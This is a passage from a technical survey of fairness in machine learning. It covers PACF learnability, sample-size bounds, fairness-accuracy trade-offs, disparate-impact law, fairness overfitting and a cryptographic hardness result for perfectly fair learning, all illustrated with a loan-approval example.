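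If ε_α is larger than α, the comparison set is empty and the accuracy condition has no effect. The set can also be empty because H contains no fair predictor. An improper learner that finds no acceptable member of H can then output a constant predictor, which meets the fairness condition.

### New people, any labels and any metric

Both conditions concern the whole population. If either applied only to the sample, a learner could meet them by memorising:

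- Suppose only accuracy were measured on the sample. A learner could give the applicants in its sample their true labels and everyone else 0.5. It would have a training error of 0 and a fairness loss of 0 on the population, but an error of 0.5 on new applicants.
- Suppose only fairness were measured on the sample. The earlier learner that gives 0.5 to everyone in its sample and applies the cut-off to everyone else would then meet both conditions, since its error on the population is 0.

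The guarantee is agnostic, so it assumes nothing about how the labels arise, and it assumes nothing about the metric either. Rothblum and Yona point out that even a member of H that labels everyone correctly may be unfair under the metric, as the cut-off is in the running example. No (0, 0.1)-fair predictor in that example has an error below 0.2025, so a guarantee of near-zero error would be impossible to meet. PACF learning therefore compares the output only with other fair predictors.

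### Relaxed PACF learning

Rothblum and Yona call the definition above strong PACF learnability. The relaxed version still requires the output to be (α, γ)-fair, but compares the learner with a smaller set of predictors. A function g turns (α, γ) into a stricter pair (α', γ'), and this set contains the members of H that are (α' − ε_α, γ' − ε_γ)-fair. In the strong version, the comparison standard approaches the required standard as the sample grows, but in the relaxed version a gap can remain however large the sample is.

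This gap can be large. Rothblum and Yona's efficient learners, which limit the total size of the violations instead of their number, have

g(α, γ) = (αγ − γ*, γ*)

for every γ* between 0 and 1. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, αγ is 0.001, so the comparison set allows a slack of at most 0.001 and a loss of at most 0.001. For the class of predictors that move the numbers away from the middle, a learner with this g would have a benchmark of about 0.25 instead of 0.2025. The extra unfairness that the regulator permits would then bring no guaranteed gain in accuracy.

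A relaxed learner must still compete with every perfectly fair predictor in H if ε_α and ε_γ are small enough. In the running example, this requirement rules out a constant predictor if H contains h(s) = s.

### Competitive does not mean useful

A PACF learner can produce a predictor that is almost as accurate as the best fair one and still useless to the bank. If the metric assigns distance 0 to every pair of people, only constant predictors are perfectly fair. Even with a slack of 0.1, almost everyone must receive nearly the same prediction, and the lowest possible error in the running example is about 0.45.

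More generally, suppose every predictor in the comparison set is within η of some constant for every person. Replacing the best predictor with its constant raises the error by at most η. So if ε is larger than η, a learner that uses its data only to find a good constant meets the PACF conditions.

A low error doesn't prove that a predictor is useful. If 95 percent of applicants repay, a predictor that approves everyone has an error of only 5 percent. Comparing a predictor's accuracy with trivial accuracy, the accuracy of the best constant predictor, is more informative. PACF learning guarantees an improvement on trivial accuracy only if the comparison set contains a predictor that beats it by more than ε.

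### Data that leave only trivial accuracy

Some group definitions of fairness can also rule out every useful predictor. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, proved that in some populations, no predictor that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than the best constant. One of their examples, put in terms of loans to two groups C and D, is as follows:

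| Group | Has savings | Share of applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | No | 3/8 | 45% |
| C | Yes | 1/8 | 75% |
| D | No | 2/8 | 75% |
| D | Yes | 2/8 | 80% |

Accepting everyone gives the trivial accuracy, 65 percent. The most accurate predictor rejects only the members of C without savings and has an accuracy of 68.75 percent. But it accepts just 36 percent of the people in C who would repay, compared with all of those in D.

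If the bank must satisfy equal opportunity exactly, any policy other than accepting everyone is less accurate. Suppose it instead rejects some members of C without savings, amounting to 1 percent of all applicants. Slightly more than half of them would default, so accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points. But the acceptance rate among people in C who would repay falls by 1.7 points, and equal opportunity requires the same fall in D. Everyone in D is likely to repay, so even the least harmful way to do this lowers accuracy by 0.44 points. Rejecting anyone else in C also lowers accuracy.

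Pinzón and colleagues also show that a predictor can satisfy equal opportunity and beat every constant if each group contains some people whose chance of having label 1 is above one half and some whose chance is below it. If accepting everyone is the best constant, the bank can reject a few people with low chances from each group, in proportions that keep the two acceptance rates equal. If rejecting everyone is the best constant, it can accept a few people with high chances in the same way. The example does not meet this condition because group D has no members whose chance is below one half.

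If a person's description determines their label, a perfectly accurate predictor satisfies equal opportunity, because it accepts everyone in each group who would repay. The problem therefore can't arise in this case either, unless everyone has the same label. Perfect metric-fairness can still require some error. In the running example, the score determines the label and the cut-off satisfies equal opportunity with no error, but every perfectly metric-fair predictor has an error of at least 0.25.

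### Constraint, weighted sum or frontier

PACF learning treats fairness as a hard constraint, in that the learner first has to meet the fairness standard and only then minimises error. An alternative is to minimise a weighted sum,

error + λ · unfairness,

where a larger λ gives fairness more weight. Konstantinov and Lampert use this objective for group fairness and leave the choice of λ to whoever deploys the learner.

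A large λ can make the constant predictor the best choice again. Suppose H contains only constants and the cut-off, and unfairness is the metric-fairness loss at γ = 0.1. In the running example, the weighted sum is 0.5 for a constant and 0.49λ for the cut-off, so the constant has the lower sum once λ exceeds about 1.02. In the example with groups C and D, if unfairness is the gap in equal opportunity, accepting everyone is best for any λ above about 0.06. A strict constraint can have the same effect, but with a constraint the bank at least knows in advance how much unfairness to expect.

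With a weighted sum, the amount of unfairness depends on the population and can change abruptly with λ. In the earlier class of predictors that move the numbers away from the middle, the best choice at λ = 0.41 is the cut-off, which treats 49 percent of pairs unfairly. At λ = 0.42, it is the predictor that moves the numbers by 0.05 and treats no pairs unfairly. The predictor that moves them by 0.075 is not the best choice at any value of λ, although no other member of the class is at least as good on both measures. It could be the best choice under a constraint with α = 0.45.

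A third approach is to find the Pareto frontier. One predictor dominates another if it is at least as fair and at least as accurate, and strictly better on at least one of the two. The frontier consists of the predictors that no other predictor dominates. At γ = 0.1, the cut-off dominates the ramp, and h(s) = s dominates the constant 0.5. But in the example with groups C and D, accepting everyone is on the frontier.

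Tracing the frontier can take a lot of computation if each point requires training a new model. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) addresses this problem for statistical parity. Its method builds on an existing technique that estimates each person's chance of having label 1 and then applies a different threshold to each group. For two equally large groups, the thresholds are 1/2 + t and 1/2 − t, and a quick search finds the smallest t that brings the gap between the groups within the chosen limit. If a regulator later tightens the limit, the bank only has to find a new t.

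Adjusting thresholds after training to meet a new fairness limit often loses more accuracy than training a model for that limit. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the model to place people close to the decision boundary of the fairest predictor. Relaxing the limit moves the thresholds and changes the decisions for people between the old and new ones, so a small relaxation can recover more accuracy when more people are near the boundary. On real-world datasets, the method's trade-offs between fairness and accuracy matched or surpassed those of methods that need retraining for each limit.

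### Reasons for and against a hard constraint

Rothblum and Yona prefer a fairness constraint to a weighted sum of fairness and accuracy because a bank may not be free to trade a regulator's fairness requirement for accuracy. A constraint also makes sense when the people who suffer from unfairness are not the ones who benefit from accuracy. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in the bank's accuracy can justify any amount of unfairness to its applicants.

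One objection to a fairness constraint is that it gives too much weight to the exact limit. With α = 0.01, it rules out a predictor with a fairness loss of 1.1 percent, however accurate, but does not favor a predictor with zero loss over one with a loss of 1 percent. Errors can also harm the people the constraint is meant to protect. If a hospital uses a predictor to choose treatments, a less accurate one may lead to worse care for every group.

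It is also hard to choose a sensible limit without knowing how much it reduces accuracy. In the running example, raising the slack from 0 to 0.1 cuts the lowest possible error from 0.25 to 0.2025. In the example with groups C and D, allowing a gap of 10 percentage points in equal opportunity raises the highest possible accuracy only from 65 to about 65.6 percent. A regulator could estimate the frontier first and then impose a point on it as a hard constraint. The bank would then not choose the limit, and the limit's effect on accuracy would be known.

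### Less discriminatory alternatives

US law on disparate impact, which concerns practices that appear neutral but disadvantage a protected group, also considers fairness and performance together. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe a three-step test. The claimant shows a disparity, the firm shows that its practice serves a legitimate business need, and the claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, define such an alternative as a model that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. Selecting every applicant would remove the gap but, they note, would clearly fail to meet the firm's business objectives. The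 law is less clear about how well an alternative must perform, and *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) describes "equally effective" as the strictest reading. According to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, the Federal Trade Commission has joined other federal agencies in no longer enforcing disparate-impact claims.

In the formulation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a firm's algorithm has no less discriminatory alternative exactly when it is already on the Pareto frontier. Laufer and colleagues argue that a firm can rarely defend itself by saying that any reduction in disparity must lower accuracy. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and 60 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second would repay. Someone who knew every applicant's outcome could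 equalise the acceptance rates by accepting everyone who would repay, plus enough defaulters to make up another 30 percent of the second group. This misclassifies 15 percent of all applicants. So if a bank's error is above 15 percent, some rule has no disparity and a lower error, although the bank may be unable to find that rule from the information it has.

Laufer and colleagues also tested a simple search on census data. They retrained a model up to 100 times on random resamples of its training data and used separate data to pick the version with the smallest disparity. On average, more retraining led to less disparity on new data, with no loss of performance. A claimant usually can't run such a search on the firm's model, because firms protect their models and data as trade secrets. Cen and colleagues therefore propose estimating the frontier for a large model by training as few as seven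 small ones and extrapolating. They have tested this method only on synthetic data.

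## How many examples fairness and accuracy need

A PACF learner must be fair and accurate for people outside its sample. The number of examples this takes depends mainly on how freely the learner can choose its predictor. A learner that always outputs the same constant has no choice to make and needs no examples to be fair.

### A finite list of candidates

Suppose a bank chose a single predictor before seeing any data. It wants the metric-fairness loss on the population to be at most 0.1 higher than on the sample, except with probability δ = 0.05. As before, the bank puts each person in only one pair, so the pairs are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of unfair pairs among n sampled pairs is more than 0.1 below the population share with probability at most exp(−2n·0.1²). This is below 0.05 for n = 150, so 300 people are enough.

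A learner that picks from 1,000 candidates after seeing the sample needs more people, because an unfair candidate might look fair by chance. Keeping the sum of all the candidates' failure probabilities within the allowed limit takes 496 pairs, or 992 people. This is only about three times as many people as a single candidate requires.

These 992 people are enough to guarantee fairness but not accuracy. To get both, the learner can keep only the candidates with a loss of at most α − 0.05 on the sample, and output the one with the lowest training error. With 4,240 people, every candidate's loss and training error are within 0.05 of their true values with probability at least 0.95. In that case, the output's true loss is at most α. The learner also keeps every candidate with a true loss of at most α − 0.1, so the output's error is at most 0.1 above the lowest error among those candidates. This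 is the PACF guarantee with ε = ε_α = 0.1. Agnostic learning without a fairness condition needs 2,120 people for the same list and tolerances. Fairness doubles the number because each observation of the loss takes two people.

Fairness requires extra examples only if the list may contain unfair candidates. In the running example with scores between 0 and 1, the metric alone guarantees that h(s) = s and h(s) = 1 − s are fair. A learner that chooses between these two needs examples only for accuracy, and 877 are enough for ε = 0.1.

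### Rademacher complexity

Adding up failure probabilities doesn't work for an infinite class, such as all linear predictors. Rothblum and Yona instead use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. Toss a fair coin for each of n people, and let σᵢ be 1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the predictor in H that best matches the coins, in the sense that it makes

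(σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) / n

as large as possible. The average of this maximum over all coin tosses is the Rademacher complexity of H on the sample.

- For a single predictor it is 0, because heads and tails cancel out on average.
- For the class of all predictors it is 1/2 if the n people have different descriptions, because some predictor gives 1 to everyone with heads and 0 to everyone with tails. A larger sample doesn't reduce it.
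- For the linear predictors h(x) = (1 + ⟨w, x⟩)/2, where the vectors w and x have length at most 1, it is at most 1/(2√n).

If the class of predictors has low complexity, a good result on the sample is unlikely to be luck. Standard theorems then bound the gap between sample and population results for every predictor in the class at once. They require a loss that changes gradually with the predictions, and the bound gets looser as the loss gets steeper.

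### Replacing the jump with a slope

The metric-fairness loss of a pair jumps from 0 to 1 when the difference in treatment exceeds the distance by more than γ. A tiny change to a predictor can therefore greatly change its loss.

Rothblum and Yona therefore replace the jump with a gradual rise. Their substitute loss is 0 if the difference in treatment exceeds the distance by at most γ, and 1 if it exceeds the distance by γ + 1/G or more. Between those points, it rises linearly with slope G. With γ = 0.1 and G = 10, the earlier predictor that moves the numbers 0.0501 away from the middle has a substitute loss of about 0.0008, compared with an original loss of about 0.41.

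The substitute never exceeds the original loss at slack γ and is never below the original loss at slack γ + 1/G. This gives a chain of three inequalities:

population loss at slack γ + 1/G
≤ substitute loss on the population
≤ substitute loss on the sample + Δ
≤ sample loss at slack γ + Δ.

According to their Theorem 2.12, the first quantity is at most the last for every predictor in H simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

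Δ = 2G · ( 4R + (4 + 17√ln(4/δ)) / √(m − 1) ).

m is the number of people in the sample, and R is the Rademacher complexity of H on (m − 1)/2 of them. The theorem also gives an upper bound on the sample loss in terms of the population loss. A steeper slope adds less to the slack but increases Δ.

### The numbers compared

For linear predictors, Rothblum and Yona use the bound R ≤ √(2/(m − 1)). With G = 10 and δ = 0.05, Δ is then about 905/√(m − 1). Reducing Δ to 0.1 requires a sample of about 82 million people.

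| What the learner may output | People needed | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| One constant predictor | 0 | Its loss is always 0 |
| One predictor chosen in advance | 300 | Hoeffding's inequality |
| Any of 1,000 candidates | 992 | Hoeffding's inequality for each candidate |
| Any linear predictor with weights of length at most 1 | about 82 million | Theorem 2.12 |

In the last row, the slack on the population is also 0.1 larger than on the sample. If Δ had to be 0.01, the theorem would require about 8.2 billion people, roughly the world's population.

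The constants in the theorem are very loose. For a class with just one predictor, R is 0, but the formula still gives 63 million people where Hoeffding's inequality gives 300. Most of the excess comes from the term 17√ln(4/δ), which arises when the proof replaces the average Rademacher complexity over all samples with its value on the actual sample. Linear predictors don't need this step, since the bound 1/(2√n) holds for every sample. Without it, and with the sharpest standard constants in the other steps, the same argument requires

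(20 + √(ln(20)/2)) / √n ≤ 0.1

for n pairs, which comes to about 90,000 people.

Even this is far more than accuracy alone requires. By a similar argument, about 2,200 people are enough to learn the most accurate linear predictor to within ε = 0.1 without a fairness condition. Fairness needs more people mainly because the substitute fairness loss can change ten times as fast as the predictions, while the error changes no faster than they do.

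A bank that wants to use a linear predictor can avoid the large numbers of examples by testing the trained predictor on 300 new people. However, this test doesn't guarantee in advance that training will produce an acceptable predictor.

### Choosing the most accurate predictor that looks fair

With Theorem 2.12, Rothblum and Yona prove that PAC learnable classes are also PACF learnable if their Rademacher complexity is small enough. Their learner considers the members of H that are (α − Δ, γ − 1/G)-fair on the sample and outputs the one with the lowest training error. According to their Theorem 4.1, the number of examples needed is the larger of m_PAC(ε, δ), which is enough for accuracy alone, and

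( (8 + 34√ln(4/δ)) / (ε_α·ε_γ − 8R) )² + 1.

R also depends on m, so this condition has to be solved for m. For linear predictors with ε_α = ε_γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m is again about 82 million.

Fairness follows from the chain of inequalities. The output's loss is at most α − Δ on the sample at slack γ − 1/G, so its loss is at most α on the population at slack γ.

The proof of accuracy has a gap. The definition of PACF learning compares the output with predictors that are fair enough on the population, but the proof ends by comparing it with predictors that are fair enough on the sample. A predictor that is fair on the population can look less fair on the sample, so the learner may reject it even though the definition includes it in the comparison.

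The other direction of Theorem 2.12 closes this gap, and Rothblum and Yona use it this way in their proof of Claim 5.5. Half of each margin then protects against accepting unfair predictors, and the other half against rejecting fair ones. The number of examples needed for fairness grows with 1/(ε_α·ε_γ)², so halving both margins multiplies it by 16. For linear predictors, the number rises from 82 million to about 1.3 billion. These classes are still PACF learnable.

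A second discrepancy is in how fast the number of examples grows as the tolerances shrink. In Theorem 1.4, the informal version in the paper's introduction, the number is proportional to 1/τ², where τ is the smallest of the tolerances ε, ε_α and ε_γ. In Theorem 4.1, which the paper proves, it is proportional to 1/τ⁴ if the three tolerances are equal. Reducing all three from 0.1 to 0.01 would multiply the number of examples by 100 according to Theorem 1.4 and by 10,000 according to Theorem 4.1.

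Hoeffding's inequality gives the faster rate for finite classes, where ε_γ doesn't matter, but the proof supports only the slower rate for infinite classes. Rothblum and Yona say fair learning needs a number of examples comparable to ordinary PAC learning, but their argument doesn't establish this for linear predictors.

### Equalised odds and the rarest group

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) studied the same problem for equalised odds. They measure a predictor's unfairness by its gap, which is the larger of the two between-group differences that equalised odds forbids.

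They first ask how many examples an auditor needs to test a given predictor. Let p be the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and true label. An auditor who flags every predictor with a gap above α/2 on the sample will, with probability above 1 − δ, clear a predictor with no gap and flag one with a gap of at least α, if the sample has more than

16·ln(32/δ) / (α²·p)

people. In the earlier example with two equally large groups, 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B would repay. The rarest combination is a member of B who would repay, with p = 0.15. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 69,000 people are enough. If B made up only 1 percent of applicants, p would be 0.003 and the number would rise to 3.4 million. These constants are conservative too, but some dependence on p is unavoidable, because only a fraction p of the sample carries information about the rarest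 combination.

Therefore, no single number of examples can work for every population. For any sample size n, some population has a rarest combination with a share of 1/(100n), which a sample of that size misses with a probability of about 99 percent. A constant predictor still passes without any data, but a learner whose output depends on the data is not guaranteed to pass.

Metric-fairness allows one bound for all populations because its loss gives little weight to small groups. Woodworth and colleagues considered similarly weighting the gaps by group size, but decided against it because a predictor could then count as approximately fair while treating a combination that makes up α/10 of the population arbitrarily badly. Rothblum and Yona's definition has this weakness, but it lets a bank know how many records it needs without knowing how rare its smallest group is.

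### Why one step of training is not enough

Hardt and colleagues had proposed correcting a finished predictor using only its outputs and people's groups. Woodworth and colleagues showed that this can leave the predictor no better than chance. For example, suppose half of the applicants repay their loans. Group membership alone predicts repayment correctly for 90 percent of applicants, and savings alone for 80 percent. Savings are equally common in both groups among applicants who repay, and also among those who don't.

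The most accurate predictor accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other, with an error of 10 percent. Its output contains no information beyond the group, so correcting it to satisfy equalised odds can only produce a constant predictor, with an error of 50 percent. A predictor that accepts everyone with savings also satisfies equalised odds, and its error is only 20 percent. A learner that ignores fairness at first would select the group-based predictor instead, because its error is lower.

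Their method therefore has two steps, each with half of the sample:

1. Among the members of H with a small gap on the first half, choose the one with the lowest training error.
2. Use the second half to correct this predictor. For each group and each output of the first step, the method chooses a probability of giving label 1. It picks the four probabilities that give the lowest error while keeping the gap small.

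If H contains a predictor with no gap, a constant times

(V/ε² + 1/α²) / p

examples are enough for a gap of at most α and an error within ε of that predictor's. V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of people whom the predictors in H can label in every possible way.

The term for fairness, 1/(α²·p), doesn't depend on H. Up to a constant, learning a fair predictor takes no more examples than testing whether one is fair. The second step makes this possible. The first step chooses from all of H, so it may pick a predictor that looks fair by luck. The second step fits only four numbers, so a lucky result is much less likely. Correcting a predictor with a gap of g in this way adds at most g to its error.

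Woodworth and colleagues also constructed a case in which, with probability at least 1/2, the first step alone leaves a gap that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors in H and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Their upper bound for the first step shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so the construction proves that the size of the class matters but not that the upper bound is tight. Rothblum and Yona's learner resembles the first step on its own, and its bound also gets worse for richer classes.

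### From perfect labels to any labels

PACF learning makes no assumption about the labels. A learner has an easier task in the realisable case, where some sufficiently fair member of H predicts every label perfectly. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, found a general way to turn a learner for the realisable case into an agnostic one:

1. Draw a sample of people without labels.
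2. Label them in every way that some member of H would, and run the realisable learner on each version. The outputs form a list of candidates.
3. Draw a sample of people with labels, and output the candidate with the lowest error on it.

One version in step 2 has the labels that the best predictor in H would give. The learner's assumption is true for that version, so the learner probably outputs a predictor close to the best one. The learner can't identify this version directly, but it can use the labelled sample in step 3 to find a candidate that is about as good.

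The method also works for PACF learning if it starts from a fair realisable learner and considers only fair candidates in step 3. It works because metric-fairness doesn't depend on labels, so relabelling people in step 2 doesn't change which predictors are fair.

The unlabelled sample must be as large as the realisable learner needs for tolerances of ε/2 and δ/2. The size of the labelled sample must be proportional to (ln K + ln(1/δ))/ε², where K is the largest number of ways H can label the unlabelled people. A thousand people can receive yes-or-no labels in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, but cut-offs on a score produce at most 1,001 of them, which reduces ln K from 693 to 6.9.

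A bank can include rejected applicants in the unlabelled sample, and should, since that sample has to represent all applicants.

The method also works in some cases where Theorem 4.1 gives no guarantee. Suppose scores are uniformly distributed, and H contains "always 1" and every predictor that gives 1 to finitely many scores and 0 to the rest. If some member of H labels everyone correctly, one example is enough to learn it. The learner outputs "always 1" if the example's label is 1 and "always 0" otherwise, and is almost certainly right. But Theorem 4.1 requires the sample to reliably reflect how every predictor in H behaves on the whole population. No sample does, because H always contains a predictor that gives 1 to everyone in the sample and 0 to everyone else.

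The fair version of the theorem leaves two details open. The best fair predictor often assigns people fractions, such as 0.62, so the realisable learner must learn from fractional labels. An infinite class can then produce infinitely many labellings, which makes the bound useless unless the learner rounds the labels, as Hopkins and colleagues do for other problems with infinitely many labels. The stated sample sizes also don't separately count the people needed to check which candidates are fair. By Hoeffding's inequality, 992 more people would be enough to check 1,000 candidates with a tolerance of 0.1.

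### Fairness overfitting in neural networks

The bounds so far depend on the class of predictors, and for large neural networks such bounds are usually too weak to be useful. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much less fair networks are on new people. They trained networks on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants and compared the parity gap between men and women on training and test data. The networks were less fair on the test data, especially when the training set was small, both with ordinary training and with three methods that penalise unfairness during training. With some of these methods, the difference between training and test data was twice as large as with ordinary training.

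Their simplest bound on the average difference, for groups of fixed sizes n₀ and n₁ with n people in total, is

( 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2) ) · √(n·I/2).

I, the mutual information between the trained network and the people's features and groups, measures how much information the network contains about its sample. If a learner doesn't use its data, I = 0 and so the bound is 0. Labels don't appear in I because the parity gap doesn't depend on them. For 1,000 people in two equal groups, the bound is 0.089·√I. If the groups have 900 and 100 members, it is 0.244·√I, almost three times as large.

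Mutual information is hard to compute for a network with many weights, so Laakom and colleagues derived tighter bounds that depend on the network's fairness losses instead of its weights. In their experiments, these bounds rose and fell closely with the observed differences. The bounds apply to the average over samples, so they don't limit how often training produces a very unfair network, as a guarantee with a δ would.

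Since the bound is smallest for equal groups, Laakom and colleagues also tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples, the parity gaps on test data were:

| Training method | Gender | Gender, balanced batches | Race | Race, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.026 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| HSIC | 0.098 | 0.008 | 0.055 | 0.016 |
| Prejudice Remover | 0.136 | 0.126 | 0.151 | 0.142 |

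All three methods penalise predictions that depend on the group, each in a different way. Balancing helped all of them, but the tenfold improvement the paper highlights occurred only in some cases. With 250 examples, the gender gap under DiffDP fell only from 0.056 to 0.042. The results also don't test the bound directly. The bound depends on the group sizes in the training set, which balanced batches don't change. It also limits how much the gap can differ between training and test data, not how large the gap on test data can be.

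### Training on the guarantee itself

A bank can also use a fairness bound as the goal of training. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) does this for group definitions such as statistical parity and equalised odds. In PAC-Bayesian theory, the learner starts with a probability distribution over predictors, called the prior, and uses the data to turn it into another, called the posterior. For each decision, it draws a predictor at random from the posterior.

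They first generalise an earlier bound for equal opportunity. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true gap between groups a and b exceeds the gap on the sample by at most

√( (K + ln(4√m_a/δ)) / (2m_a) ) + √( (K + ln(4√m_b/δ)) / (2m_b) ),

where m_a and m_b are the group sizes. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and it is 0 if the learner ignores its data. For groups of 10,000 and 1,000 people and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.084 at K = 0 and 0.107 at K = 5. About three quarters of it comes from the smaller group.

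Bastian and colleagues then derive a tighter bound by combining an upper limit on one group's rate with a lower limit on the other's. The improvement is largest for rates near 0 or 1. Suppose 2 percent of a group of 1,000 people receive label 1 in the sample, K is 5, and the failure probability for this one limit is 0.0125. The older inequality puts the true rate at no more than 10.2 percent, and the newer one at no more than 5.2 percent.

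Predictions can be fair on average even when each predictor is very unfair. If one predictor accepts everyone in group a and nobody in group b, and another does the opposite, choosing between them by coin flip gives both groups the same acceptance rate. But every decision still comes from a predictor with the largest possible gap between the groups' acceptance rates. Bastian and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for a fixed predictor that takes a weighted majority vote.

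Their algorithm minimises

(1 − λ)·(bound on error) + λ·(bound on unfairness),

so the bank receives a predictor together with a guarantee for it. They tested it on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit and medical spending, using votes among simple rules that each compare one feature with a threshold. The bounds were close to the values on test data, except for the fixed majority vote on the medical data, which have the most features. On some datasets the majority vote had a lower error than the random choice but a larger parity gap.

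Bastian and colleagues tried seven values of λ in their experiments, including λ = 1, at which error doesn't count. For each dataset, they reported the predictor with the best fairness bound, whatever its error. A constant predictor would do very well by that standard, so a bank that uses the method should choose λ using both the fairness bound and the error bound.

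## When computation leaves only the constant predictor

The learner from the previous section needs a limited number of examples, but it could take far too long to search a large class for the most accurate predictor that seems fair. Rothblum and Yona proved that requiring perfect metric-fairness can make even a trivial learning problem intractable. In their example, a simple predictor is perfectly fair and perfectly accurate, but no polynomial-time learner that must be perfectly fair does noticeably better than a constant predictor.

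### A metric with hidden counterparts

In a simplified version of their Theorem 6.1, n yes-or-no facts describe each applicant, and all 2ⁿ descriptions are equally common. The last fact, say, whether the applicant has savings, determines the label. The bank knows this, so without a fairness condition it has nothing to learn. It can give 1 to everyone with savings and 0 to everyone else, and this savings rule is never wrong.

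The metric is one of two kinds:

- Under the open metric, any two different people are at distance 1. This metric forbids nothing, so the savings rule is perfectly fair.
- Under the paired metric, everyone also has one counterpart at distance 0. A secret string k of n − 1 bits determines who it is. To get from a person to their counterpart, change the answers that k marks with a 1, and change the last answer too.

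Counterparts have opposite labels, but a perfectly fair predictor must predict repayment for both with the same probability p. The chance of a wrong label is p for the one who would default and 1 − p for the one who would repay, which averages to 1/2. Everyone belongs to such a pair, so under the paired metric every perfectly fair predictor has an error of exactly 1/2.

The learner receives a full description of the metric, so the description must not reveal k. Rothblum and Yona hide it with two tools from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it except with negligible probability. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, and any one-way function yields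 a pseudorandom generator.

Let G be a generator that stretches n − 1 bits to 2n bits, and let y be a public string of 2n bits. For two people with different labels, a string of n − 1 bits records which of their first n − 1 answers differ. If G maps this string to y, the distance between the two people is 0. Any other two different people are at distance 1.

If y = G(k), this is the paired metric. If y is truly random, it is almost certainly the open metric, because G has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ outputs among the 2²ⁿ possible strings. For n = 100, the chance that a random y is an output of G is below 4 in 10³¹. Anyone can compute the distance between two given people, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish the paired metric from the open one.

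### Why the learner cannot do better than a constant

Suppose an efficient learner, given the open metric, outputs a predictor with an error noticeably below 1/2 with probability q.

1. Someone who wants to know whether a string y is random could run the learner on the metric that y defines, generate some applicants, and estimate the error of the output.
2. If the learner succeeded much less often with the paired metric, this would be an efficient test that tells the outputs of G from random strings. No such test exists, so the learner also succeeds with probability of about q when it is given the paired metric.
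3. Under the paired metric, every predictor with an error below 1/2 is unfair. The learner therefore violates perfect fairness with a probability of about q.

A learner that almost never violates perfect fairness must have q close to 0. Its error is then almost always close to 1/2 even when it is given the open metric, although the savings rule would be fair and always right.

Improper learning doesn't help, because the argument applies to any predictor the learner could output. More examples don't help either, because with n = 100, a sample of a million people contains a pair of counterparts with a probability of only about 4 in 10¹⁹. A learner with unlimited time could try every possible k, but at a billion strings per second this would take about 20 trillion years.

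Rothblum and Yona say that their metrics satisfy the triangle inequality. In the simplified version, this is true if k is the only string that G turns into y. The inequality fails in their full version, where people are points in a ball and the signs of their coordinates serve as the answers. Two people with the same signs are at distance 1 from each other but at distance 0 from the same counterparts. Setting the distance between people with the same signs to 0 fixes this without affecting the rest of the argument.

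### What approximate fairness permits

Two random people are counterparts with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the savings rule treats all other pairs fairly. The rule is therefore (α, 0)-fair under both metrics for any α of at least 1/2ⁿ, and a learner can output it without knowing which of the two metrics applies.

Approximate fairness avoids the computational problem by permitting the violations that are hard to find. Under the paired metric, the savings rule treats every applicant as differently as possible from a counterpart at distance 0. An applicant could not efficiently find their counterpart, since that would mean inverting G. But two counterparts who happened to meet could immediately prove the unfairness.

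Rothblum and Yona concede that the metrics are "arguably contrived". Their theorem rules out a learner that is efficient, perfectly fair and accurate for every metric, but they leave open whether natural kinds of metric are easier.

### Perfect fairness with an ordinary metric

Perfect fairness alone is easy to extend from a sample to everyone. Suppose the bank has used the linear program of Dwork and colleagues to choose fair numbers h(xᵢ) for the people in its sample. It can give each new person x the smallest of the values h(xᵢ) + d(x, xᵢ), or 1 if they are all above 1. If the metric satisfies the triangle inequality, this predictor is perfectly metric-fair for the same reason as the predictor d(x, x₀) in an earlier section.

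How accurate this is depends on the metric. Under the open metric, every new person is at distance 1 from everyone in the sample and so receives 1. If applicants have scores between 0 and 1 and the distance between two applicants is |s − s'|, almost every new applicant is close to someone in a large sample, so the numbers chosen for the sample carry over to new applicants.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, achieve perfect fairness with metrics of this ordinary kind. In their setting, people arrive one at a time, and the decision-maker chooses between two options for each person and sees only the outcome of the chosen one. Each person has d features between 0 and 1, and the allowed difference in treatment between two people is proportional to the distance between their features. They assume that the expected benefit of each option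 is linear in the features. Their algorithms compute decision rules by linear programming, and every rule they use is perfectly fair.

The drawback is the number of decisions needed to learn a good rule. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total benefit lost over T decisions, compared with the best fair rule, grows no faster than √T for up to three features and T^((d−2)/(d−1)) for d features when d is four or more. Reducing the resulting bound on the average loss per decision tenfold takes a hundred times as many decisions with three features and a billion times as many with ten. Xue and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on these rates when distance is measured in one common way.

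### Limiting the total size of violations

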